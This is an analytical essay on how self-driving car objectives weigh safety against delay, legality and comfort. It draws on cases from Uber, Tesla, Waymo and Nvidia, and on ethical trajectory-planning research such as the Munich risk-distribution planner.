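Nvidia has published more of the form of its objective. After imitation, *Alpamayo-R1* uses reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward. A large language model grades the car's stated reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation. A rule-based check gives 1 point if the car's movement matches its stated decision and 0 if it doesn't. The third part scores the trajectory itself, which in effect has this penalty:

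penalty = λ₁ × (distance from the recorded drive)² + λ₂ × collision + λ₃ × jerk

The objective has no separate term for delay. The car loses points for being in a different place from the recorded driver, so it is penalized for waiting if that driver passed the van, whether or not it holds anyone up, and for passing safely if that driver waited. The value of time therefore comes from the recorded drivers, while the λ weights set how much collisions and jerky movements matter relative to copying those drivers.

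People wrote or checked about a tenth of the reference explanations, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the rest. The explanations identify what the car should respond to, such as a pedestrian near the kerb, so those models' judgements become part of the objective.

The carmaker Xiaomi still uses a weighted sum for reinforcement learning. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) lists terms for progress, staying in the drivable area, time to collision, collisions, leaving the road and comfort. A learned model generates the simulated scenes, but Xiaomi's engineers chose the terms that score the driving.

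Much less is public about Tesla's standard. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, published in 2026, draws on interviews with nine former data labellers and a former engineer. The labellers watched clips from cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, marked good and bad driving, and reported problems to engineers. The cars in the clips often exceeded the speed limit. If labellers accept a car that speeds along with the traffic or rolls through a stop sign, they accept a trade-off between legality and progress. Four former employees also told Reuters that staff had trained the software on particular hazards before public demonstrations. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions, so this account comes mostly from former employees.

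Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, described its early methods more openly. In its first demonstration, a car learned to follow a lane by reinforcement learning from the safety driver's interventions, so the objective depended on when the driver felt the need to take over. By 2019, Wayve was focusing on copying human driving, and its system learned a motion plan from recordings (Wayve, 2019). That account is too old to show how Wayve trains its current system.

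### Do learned objectives capture more, or hide the choice?

*Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans* (Shirouzu, Reuters, July 2026) reported both sides of this argument. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, said that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers didn't expect. Nissan plans to use Wayve's system, and its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the most advanced but said it was hard to see how it makes decisions. Waymo said that end-to-end models alone can't guarantee safety at scale.

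Xu and colleagues give two examples of the first problem. A car may reasonably put a wheel off the road to avoid an emergency, but NAVSIM gives a score of zero if any corner leaves the drivable area. Its time-to-collision term is also hard to calculate for a flock of birds. Human raters can judge both cases without a rule written in advance. The car trained only on the safety reward drove unnaturally, which suggests that learned objectives also pick up conventions that are hard to list.

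This doesn't make learned objectives safer overall. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies the safety of autonomous systems at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he wouldn't call either approach safer than the other. A car trained against a learned grader can also learn to drive poorly in ways that the grader mistakenly scores highly. Nvidia limits this by penalising the model for moving too far from the behaviour it learned through imitation, which again gives more weight to the original drivers.

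The case for learning is strongest where people see many examples and can recognise good driving, such as how to edge past a van or when to let someone merge. It is weak for rare crashes, because clips of ordinary driving and people's choices between them do not show how heavily to penalise a collision or how much risk to accept. A written collision penalty or risk limit can specify this, but someone still has to choose its value.

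Learning does mostly hide the choice from outsiders. A hand-written formula can also come from trial and error, but anyone who has it can calculate the crash rate it allows. No one can do that by inspecting a neural network's parameters. Developers can still test a learned reward by using it to score pairs of clips that differ only in how long the car waits or how far it stays from a cyclist. From the differences in score, they can estimate how much added delay offsets a given gain in clearance. A policy trained only by imitation has no separate score to test, so developers would have to run it in simulation and lengthen the wait until the car passes.

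## What trade-offs have cars on the road shown?

Companies rarely publish the weights in their cars' software, but outsiders have learned about a few trade-offs from a crash investigation, a recall, a settings menu and an interview.

### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the modified Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, obtained the car's data and the design of its braking system, and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

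The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. It then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and it didn't alert the operator when that second began. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

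Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would make extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that didn't exist. Such manoeuvres jolt the people inside and can surprise the driver behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while in self-driving mode. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind, although the count alone doesn't show that unnecessary braking was the cause.

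| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The software detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | It switched between "other" and "vehicle", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | It classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
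| 1.2 s | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 s | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

Errors in recognising Herzberg and predicting her path used up more than four of the 5.6 seconds. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. The NTSB also found that the design didn't account for jaywalking pedestrians. The braking rule, which Uber had chosen deliberately, then used up most of the remaining time.

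The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what that rule cost. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s (43 mph), about 22 metres from the point of impact. A car that starts at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d has a final speed of

√(v² − 2ad)

Braking at 7 m/s² immediately would have lowered the impact speed to about 18 mph. But under the jerk limit, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², so if Uber had removed only the delay, the impact speed would still have been 30 to 35 mph. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Removing the delay would have helped much more if Uber had also relaxed the limits on braking.

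The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off in self-driving mode. Both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's system, because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path across the road. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

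The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber relied on the operator to compensate for its decision to make the car brake less readily, but its software did not warn her until a fifth of a second before impact.

The public learned about this trade-off in stages. In May 2018 the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported a preliminary NTSB finding that emergency braking was off while the car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Streetsblog California (2018) reported a claim by two anonymous Uber sources that the company had made its braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. The final report, published 20 months after the crash, disclosed the one-second rule and the numerical limits. By then Uber had changed the software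 to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only soften an impact, and to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. It had also made Volvo's emergency braking available in self-driving mode.

### Tesla's rolling stops

A written rule for breaking a traffic law is easier to identify. In October 2020 Tesla added one to the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. The rule let cars pass through all-way stops without stopping. Tesla set out the details in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The car would roll through at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held:

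- the driver had enabled the feature
- the car was approaching an all-way stop
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- visibility was sufficient
- every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

According to CarExpert, Tesla's rolling-stop feature belonged to an "Assertive" profile that also kept a closer gap to the car in front and changed lanes more often. Tesla had plainly chosen this behaviour. If a car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², rolling through at 5.6 mph instead of stopping saves only about 1.25 seconds, plus any time spent standing still. The people in the car and the queue behind it gain that time. The added risk falls mainly on anyone the car has failed to detect, because a full stop gives both sides longer to notice each other. The rule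 still has some justification, since human drivers do the same.

Tesla said it knew of no collisions or injuries related to the feature. How reassuring that is depends on how often cars used it. After N uses without a collision, the highest collision rate that the evidence can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, is roughly

3 / N

A million rolling stops without a collision would be compatible with a collision risk of up to 1 in 333,000 per stop. Tesla's filing doesn't give the number of times the rolling-stop feature was used.

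Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022, and on 20 January it decided to recall the 53,822 cars with the software and disable the feature through an update. Tesla estimated that 100% of the cars had the defect, because the software was working as designed.

A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 Teslas, again partly because FSD didn't always come to a complete stop. Tesla had said in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that later versions wouldn't contain the feature, so these incomplete stops presumably had another cause, though a pedestrian couldn't have told them apart from the deliberate ones.

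### From "Sloth" to "Mad Max"

Tesla now lets drivers choose among several trade-offs. They used to set how far above the speed limit FSD could go. In version 14, released in October 2025, the speed instead depends on the profile they choose, the speed limit and surrounding traffic. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025) quotes the release notes: "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." The same month, Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, in which the car drives faster and changes lanes more often than in Hurry, the next most assertive profile.

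Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes five driving profiles but gives no figures for their speeds or following distances. Sloth, the default, drives under the speed limit. Chill uses slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible, Standard matches the flow of traffic, and Hurry and Mad Max are progressively faster. In one driver's test, reported in LarrysWorld's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, only Sloth stayed within the limit, and Standard exceeded it by 5 to 10 mph.

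Software updates can also change how a profile drives, sometimes considerably, according to *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some owners complained that Standard was too fast, while others found that Mad Max drove below the limit. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated that the company wouldn't bring back the maximum-speed setting, which he called an "anti pattern". Tesla wants the car to learn its occupants' preferences instead. The driver still has to pay any speeding fine, and pedestrians and other drivers have no say in which profile a car uses.

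Shepardson's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reported that NHTSA contacted Tesla about Mad Max within days. This enquiry is separate from a formal investigation that the agency had opened on 7 October, before Mad Max appeared. That investigation, described in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million cars and mostly concerns cars that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes. It began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

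In December the agency sent Tesla questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which doesn't mention speeding or the profiles in its definition of the alleged defect. The agency asked for dozens of details about each incident, including the software version and the time between the first alert and the violation, but not the selected profile, so even complete answers might not show whether violations are more common under the assertive profiles. Tesla got an extension to 23 February 2026 for some answers, partly because it still had 8,313 records to review by hand (NHTSA, 2026).

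In March 2026 Electrek counted this as one of three federal investigations into FSD then under way. NHTSA had just upgraded the one that concerns crashes in poor visibility. The agency doesn't appear to have published any conclusion about Mad Max. The OECD's *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025) lists the profile as a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an incident, in which harm occurred.

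A newer complaint concerns speeding by Tesla's robotaxis, which have no driver to hold responsible. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, supported by three videos, about a fleet of roughly 1,000 vehicles. On 9 October 2026 the agency began considering whether to grant it. None of the four reports it listed involved a crash.

Crash records may not settle the question either. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified further deaths in the federal data, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn from it. A report that the system was engaged also doesn't show that the system caused the crash.

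### How far above the limit?

In Europe, Tesla doesn't offer the five profiles, but it let drivers set FSD to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. The Swedish Transport Administration objected in an April 2026 letter, which Reuters obtained through a freedom of information request. The agency wanted the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed this ability, according to the Reuters report, which TimesLIVE published as *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026). Officials in Estonia and Denmark, which had approved the system, pointed out that the driver remains responsible.

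Tesla then lowered the maximum margin to 10%. The Dutch vehicle authority confirmed the change on 3 November 2026, according to Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită*. The margin now also returns to zero at the start of each trip. Lautier, in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*, writes that Germany had demanded the 10% cap as a condition of its support, while Sweden still wants no margin. The EU vote was due in December at the earliest.

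The two margins imply very different trade-offs. In a 30 km/h zone, the old margin allowed 45 km/h, which saves 40 seconds per kilometre but gives the car 2.25 times as much kinetic energy in a crash, since energy rises with the square of speed. The new margin allows 33 km/h, which saves 11 seconds per kilometre and raises the energy by 21%.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" driving

Waymo's driverless taxis had a reputation for excessive caution, but in November 2025 Katherine Bindley reported in the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that they had become less cautious. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive" and had to do so to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. A hesitant car holds up everybody behind it, so the change benefits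 other road users as well as passengers. People who shared the streets with the cars described illegal U-turns and faster starts at green lights.

Ludwick's statement is good evidence that Waymo wanted more assertive driving, but it doesn't establish that Waymo wanted each of these manoeuvres. An illegal U-turn could come from a lower weight on traffic law, a missed sign, a map error or human drivers' habits in the training data. Waymo hasn't published the change in its objective.

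The same caution applies to Waymo's failures around school buses. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round such a bus. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to correct the fault.

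The public evidence doesn't show that the recall was connected to the assertive driving reported shortly before it. In the Atlanta case, the car stopped and then went around the front of the bus. Software might do this if it failed to keep detecting the stop arm, if it treated the bus like a stop sign, where a car may go after stopping, or if it gave too much weight to progress. The first explanation is a perception fault, the second is a wrong rule, and only the third is a trade-off between safety and delay.

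Waymo reported that, over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo also analyzed insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on Waymo's own crash reports, but Waymo's involvement means the study wasn't fully independent.

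These totals can't show how the more assertive driving affected safety. Suppose Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 8% of the human rate for the first 107 million miles, and a software change then doubled it to 16% for the last 20 million. The average over all 127 million miles would be 9.3%, which still rounds to a 91% reduction. Detecting such a change would require crash rates for each software version, and serious crashes are so rare that gathering enough data might take a long time.

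### Inferring the objective from the driving

A car's speed seems to reveal how its software values time, but the inference needs a model of risk. Suppose a planner chooses the speed v that minimises

cost per kilometre = c/v + k × vⁿ

Here c is the weight on travel time, k is the weight on risk and n describes how steeply expected harm rises with speed. The cost is lowest when

c/k = n × vⁿ⁺¹

If harm rises with the square of speed, a car that chooses 45 km/h instead of 30 km/h puts about 3.4 times as much weight on time relative to risk. If harm rises with the fourth power, the same choice implies 7.6 times as much. An observer who knows only the speed can't tell which figure is right. The planner may also not weigh time against risk at all, and instead follow a target speed that an engineer or driver set. The ratio would then describe how the car behaves, not what its software calculates.

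Comparing settings is more informative than observing a single drive. A tester could take the same Tesla, with the same software version, along the same route under Sloth and then Mad Max. Because the cameras and perception software would be the same, a consistent difference in speed, following distance or lane changes over many runs would have to come mainly from the profile. The test wouldn't recover the weights, but it would show how much time each profile saves and how much it reduces clearance. Differences between software versions are harder to interpret because an update can change perception, prediction and the objective at once.

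Repeated behaviour can also rule out some claims about an objective. If a car regularly exceeds a speed limit that it displays correctly, the limit can't be working as a hard constraint. A single failure is much weaker evidence. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's software spent most of the available time without predicting that anyone would be in its path, but someone who saw only the crash might have concluded that the software gave pedestrians very little weight. Investigators needed the recorded classifications to find that fault and the design documents to find the deliberate delay.

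Waymo could look for the cause of the school bus violations by replaying the scenes in its simulator. If the car waits when engineers give it the correct position of the stop arm, perception was at fault. If it still goes, they can lower the reward for progress and run the scene again. If the car then waits, it was probably trading the law against delay. If it still goes, it has probably learned or been given the wrong rule. Outsiders can't run either test, even if they film the car passing the bus.

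## Who bears the risk when the weights change?

Uber's braking rule and Tesla's speed profiles trade safety against comfort or time, but the weights in an objective function also affect who bears the risk. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander discuss a car between a small car on its left and a truck on its right. Keeping left within its lane protects its own occupants, because a collision with the small car would hurt them less than one with the truck. Keeping right protects the people in the small car. The truck driver is fairly safe either way.

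Suppose the left position puts 3 units of risk on the occupants and 5 on the people in the small car, while the right position reverses these amounts. The total is 8 in both cases. The vehicle keeps left if its objective function gives slightly more weight to the occupants, and right if it gives slightly more to everyone else. Both designs would cause the same number of injuries, but to different people.

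Menon and Alexander point out that risk can also move between groups while the total falls. If serious injuries in a city fell from 100 a year to 60, but those among cyclists rose from 30 to 40, cycling would be more dangerous even though the roads were safer overall.

### Estimating each person's risk

A planner that compares people's risks needs a number for each of them. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner from the Technical University of Munich that calculates

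risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

for every road user and every path the car could take. Geisslinger and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

To estimate the probability of a collision, the planner uses a neural network that predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds, as a spread of possible positions around the most likely one. It then calculates how likely those positions are to overlap with the car's own.

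Harm runs from 0 to 1 and represents the chance of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road users A and B, with masses m and speeds v, meeting at an angle α, the change in A's speed is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

If an 1,800 kg car moving at 8 m/s collides head-on with a cyclist riding at 5 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's velocity changes by 12.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s. The planner converts these changes into harm using curves fitted to US crash records, one for people inside vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. It ignores age and gender, which ethics committees and the law in many countries rule out as factors. Since risk varies along a path, the planner uses the highest risk each person faces on it.

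### Two positions beside a cyclist

Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while a truck approaches in the other lane. The car could take position X, close to the cyclist, or position Y, closer to the truck. The risks in this example are hypothetical.

| Position | Occupant | Cyclist | Total | Highest individual risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

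A planner that minimises total risk picks X. A planner that protects the worst-off person picks Y, because nobody bears more than 5 units under Y, and so does one that reduces the gap in risk between the occupant and the cyclist. A planner that minimises a weighted total would also pick Y if it counted a unit of risk to the cyclist more than 1.5 times as much as a unit to the occupant.

Reducing the gap can leave the worst-off person less safe. If a third position put 6 units on each person, the gap would be zero, and a planner that minimized only the gap would choose that position, even though both people would be safer in Y.

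### The Munich planner's five principles

The first principle is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner generates many paths and sorts them into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the risk limit, and valid. It considers only paths from the best level available. Among valid paths, it minimises the sum of the costs for risk, delay and discomfort. If no path is valid, it minimises the risk cost alone.

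That risk cost combines the other four principles. Geisslinger and colleagues write it as

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk across all detected road users, including the car's occupants.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two of them, and represents equality.
- J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
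- J_R reduces the weight of risk to people who are responsible for creating it.

The third term, J_M, comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off, but it differs from the worst-off rule in the example because it ignores probability. If a head-on crash with the truck is the greatest possible harm in both X and Y, and is equally severe in each, J_M is the same for both, however likely the crash is in each.

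Leaving responsibility, delay and comfort aside, the choice between X and Y then depends on the first two weights:

cost of X = 4 w_B + 4 w_E

cost of Y = 4.5 w_B + 1 w_E

With equal weights, X has a cost of 8 and Y has a cost of 5.5, so the planner picks Y. It switches to X once the weight on average risk is more than six times the weight on equality.

Geisslinger and colleagues take the average over road users so that the weights mean the same in crowded and empty scenes. The cyclist's 6 units therefore add 3 to the average when she and the occupant are the only people present, but only 0.6 if the car detects eight others. The penalties for delay and discomfort don't shrink in the same way, so in a crowd the car may accept more risk to her for the same saving in time.

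### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner, set to equal weights, with two others in 2,000 simulated scenes from the US, Europe and China. Some scenes came from real recordings, and the team designed others to be dangerous. The "selfish" planner minimised only the car's own risk, and the "standard" planner did not account for risk.

The comparison used the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The selfish and ethical planners, which both considered risk, lowered it for every group compared with the standard planner. With the ethical planner, the car's occupants were about as safe as with the selfish one, and other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced clearly lower risks. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than people in vehicles, because a collision hurts them more.

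The simulated accidents gave weaker support, because the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the small number of accidents and inaccuracies in the risk model. The experiment therefore shows that the ethical planner lowers the risks it calculates, but not yet that it would prevent many injuries. The team also left the responsibility term out of the test because the other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did.

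*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's side. A driver may not expect a car overtaking through the blind spot to cut in, so the manoeuvre is less predictable for the driver than for the car. This point about what each side knows is sound. The paper also says the planner ignores differences in severity, which seems wrong, because the planner's harm formula gives the lighter party the larger change in speed.

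Their own planner estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's next move, and can minimise the car's risk, other people's risk or the average of the two. Across 683 simulated scenes, switching from the car's risk alone to the average raised the car's calculated risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the calculated risk for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The effect on progress was small. With moderate uncertainty, the car covered about 1% less distance at T-junctions and about 1% more when merging. However, the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the risk percentages again measure risk as the planner calculates it, not crashes.

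### Weighing several people's reasons

People on the road care about more than risk. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scores paths by how well they satisfy three parties: a policymaker who wants cars to obey lane rules, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants safety and comfort. In the paper's scenario, a car is stuck behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit. No one is coming the other way, but a double solid line prohibits overtaking. When the score falls below 0.7, the car evaluates staying behind or overtaking with a small, medium or large gap.

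The score of a path is

score = B × (w₁ × policymaker + w₂ × driver + w₃ × cyclist)

The weights add up to 1, and each party's satisfaction is an average over the path, between 0 and 1. It starts to fall when the car crosses the centre line, follows for longer than the driver's patience lasts, or comes too close to the cyclist. With distances in metres and time in seconds, each shortfall x reduces the relevant satisfaction to

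e^(−0.2x)

The cyclist's satisfaction also falls if the car follows too closely for too long.

With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Suryana and colleagues describe the small-gap overtake as putting the driver first, with limited concern for the cyclist and the policymaker. The formula helps explain why equal weights favour it. Crossing the line by one metre reduces the policymaker's satisfaction to 0.82 at that moment, as does one second beyond the driver's patience for the driver, or passing one metre too close for the cyclist. Ten seconds beyond the driver's patience reduce the driver's satisfaction to 0.14, while crossing the line by two metres reduces the policymaker's only to 0.67. The formula's constant of 0.2 therefore determines how delay, legality and clearance trade off before anyone chooses the weights, though the team says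 developers can adjust it.

The factor B is meant to prevent developers from ignoring anyone:

B = (1 − D / 0.577) × 3 × smallest weight

D is the root-mean-square difference between the weights and one third. B is 1 for equal weights, about 0.40 if the driver has 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, and 0 if anyone's weight is 0. But B depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number and can't change which path scores best. A developer could give the cyclist a weight of 0.01 and the car would still choose a path.

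When Suryana and colleagues varied the weights, small changes were enough to switch the chosen path. These made-up scores, which leave out B, show how that happens:

| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.31, 0.33, 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.833 | 0.828 |
| Large gap | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.827 | 0.831 |

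Moving less than 0.03 of weight from the policymaker to the cyclist makes the vehicle leave her much more room. A gradual change in the weights can therefore have no effect on a cyclist for a while and then suddenly make a large difference.

### May a car favour its occupants?

Companies have a commercial reason to favour the people inside the car, because those people or their employers pay for it. Menon and Alexander cite research in which potential customers preferred a car that put its passengers' safety first. One argument for allowing companies to favour passengers is that autonomous vehicles may be safer than human drivers, but people have to buy them for anyone to benefit.

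The main argument against increasing a cyclist's risk is that the cyclist gets no benefit from the trip, never agreed to the risk and has no bodywork for protection. Menon and Alexander add that nobody explicitly agreed to the risks from human drivers either, so lack of consent can't be an objection to autonomous vehicles alone. It is still a reason not to increase a cyclist's risk beyond what human drivers already impose.

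Choosing X in the two-position example doesn't in itself show favouritism, because X also has the lower total. Suppose instead that X put 8 units of risk on the cyclist, for a total of 10. If a planner still chose X over Y, which totals 9, it would be adding 4 units to the cyclist's risk to reduce the occupant's by 3, and equal concern for everyone's risk couldn't justify that.

*Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios* goes to the other extreme and puts the safety of pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users above everything else. Applied strictly, this rule would let a car greatly increase its occupants' risk to reduce a cyclist's very slightly. Tolksdorf and colleagues' results also count against ignoring the occupants. When their planner considered only other people's risk, it produced the highest overall risk of the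 three versions. Compared with the version that counted everyone, it put the car in significantly more danger without consistently making others much safer. Counting occupants and outsiders equally seems the better starting point. If society wants, the people a collision would hurt most could then be given extra weight.

### Should people who create risk bear more of it?

The Munich planner's responsibility term gives less weight to the risk of someone who breaks a traffic rule. The planner works out where each road user could legally go. If a collision could happen only outside that area, it holds that person responsible. It also assigns a little responsibility to every motor vehicle because of its mass, and some to a driver who could have avoided the collision, such as one following another car. Each person gets a value r from 0 to just below 1, and the term is

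J_R = sum of r × risk

In the preprint, the responsibility term J_R is a sum, while J_B is an average. With two people, J_B and J_R together would reward the planner for increasing a person's risk whenever r is above 0.5, contrary to what Geisslinger and colleagues intend. Dividing J_R by the number of people solves this.

With that correction, suppose the weight on equality is a quarter of the weight on average risk. The planner picks Y if the cyclist has done nothing wrong, but X if she has broken a rule and r is above 0.25. She then bears 6 units instead of 4.

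Geisslinger and colleagues defend the principle as fair, and as a deterrent to pedestrians who might step into the road knowing the car will stop. But the usual penalty for a cyclist who runs a red light is a fine, not a greater chance of injury. The car also can't determine why someone broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's point that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for their life, and reply that software has to work with limited information. That limitation seems a good reason to keep r small. Weighing fault can also conflict with reducing harm, as in nuTonomy's test, where ranking the car's own fault first led to a faster impact.

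### Road users the car detects poorly

A planner can distribute only the risks it has estimated. Suppose the software underestimates the cyclist's risk by half, putting it at 3 units in X and 2 in Y. The totals become 5 and 7, the highest individual risks 3 and 5, and the gaps 1 and 3. All three rules now select X, where her true risk is 6. Underestimating her risk by a fifth is enough to switch the worst-off rule to X. If the car fails to detect her, the calculation leaves out her risk entirely.

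If the software makes these errors more often for groups such as children or people cycling at night, it will consistently expose them to more risk, even with equal weights, and nobody reading the objective function would notice. Uber left a gap of this kind when it failed to design for jaywalking pedestrians. A responsibility discount could make this worse, because the people whose movements the software predicts badly may also be those it treats as responsible.

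Geisslinger and colleagues model only uncertainty about where road users will go, not errors in detecting them, and warn that bias in the model automatically affects the planner's ethical decisions. Finding the bias would require testing detection and prediction separately for each group. Giving a group more weight could compensate for a known underestimate of its risk, but it wouldn't help people the car fails to detect.

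### Legal and practical objections

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner soon after its publication, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Suryana and colleagues, the paper objected that it was unclear how the team had selected the principles, how the planner resolves conflicts between them, and how its decisions fit the law and society's expectations. Tolksdorf and colleagues report a further criticism, that some of the principles can directly oppose each other. This happens in the two-position example, where average risk favours X and equality favours Y.

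One reply is that explicit weights at least show how the planner settles such conflicts. But Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend any weights or a maximum acceptable risk. They want society to set both by consensus, and used equal weights only for the test.

The path with the best score may also be illegal, as in the overtaking scene. Suryana and colleagues reply that their method reveals the conflict without endorsing the violation, and that developers can give the policymaker more weight. They also admit that police may see crossing a solid line as simply illegal, not as a matter of degree. If the law allows no exception, a hard constraint would represent it better than a larger weight.

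Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that when a car faces a dilemma about whom to hit, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given what the car can know and how tyres grip. Her argument may well remove the need to distribute harm in an emergency, but a car still distributes risk earlier, when it chooses its speed and its distance from a cyclist.

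The risk estimates may also be too rough for fine comparisons. In the two-position example, the totals differ by only one unit in eight, so a modest error could reverse their order. Geisslinger and colleagues reply that imperfect models are no reason to leave ethics out of the software. That is reasonable, since a planner that ignores other people's risk still distributes it. But a manufacturer would need to know how large the errors are before claiming that its cars distribute risk fairly.

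## Why are an engineer's choices of weights moral choices?

Engineers often adjust weights until the car drives well, which can look like a purely technical task. But the weights also determine how much risk one person bears to save another person time. The argument that choosing them is a moral act has four steps:

1. A weight determines who waits and who faces danger. If the car behind the delivery van gives delay more weight, its passenger may arrive sooner while the oncoming cyclist faces more risk.
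2. Every car with the same software applies the same weight, so the choice works like a policy.
3. The cyclist hasn't agreed to the policy and probably doesn't know about it.
4. The developers could have chosen a different weight.

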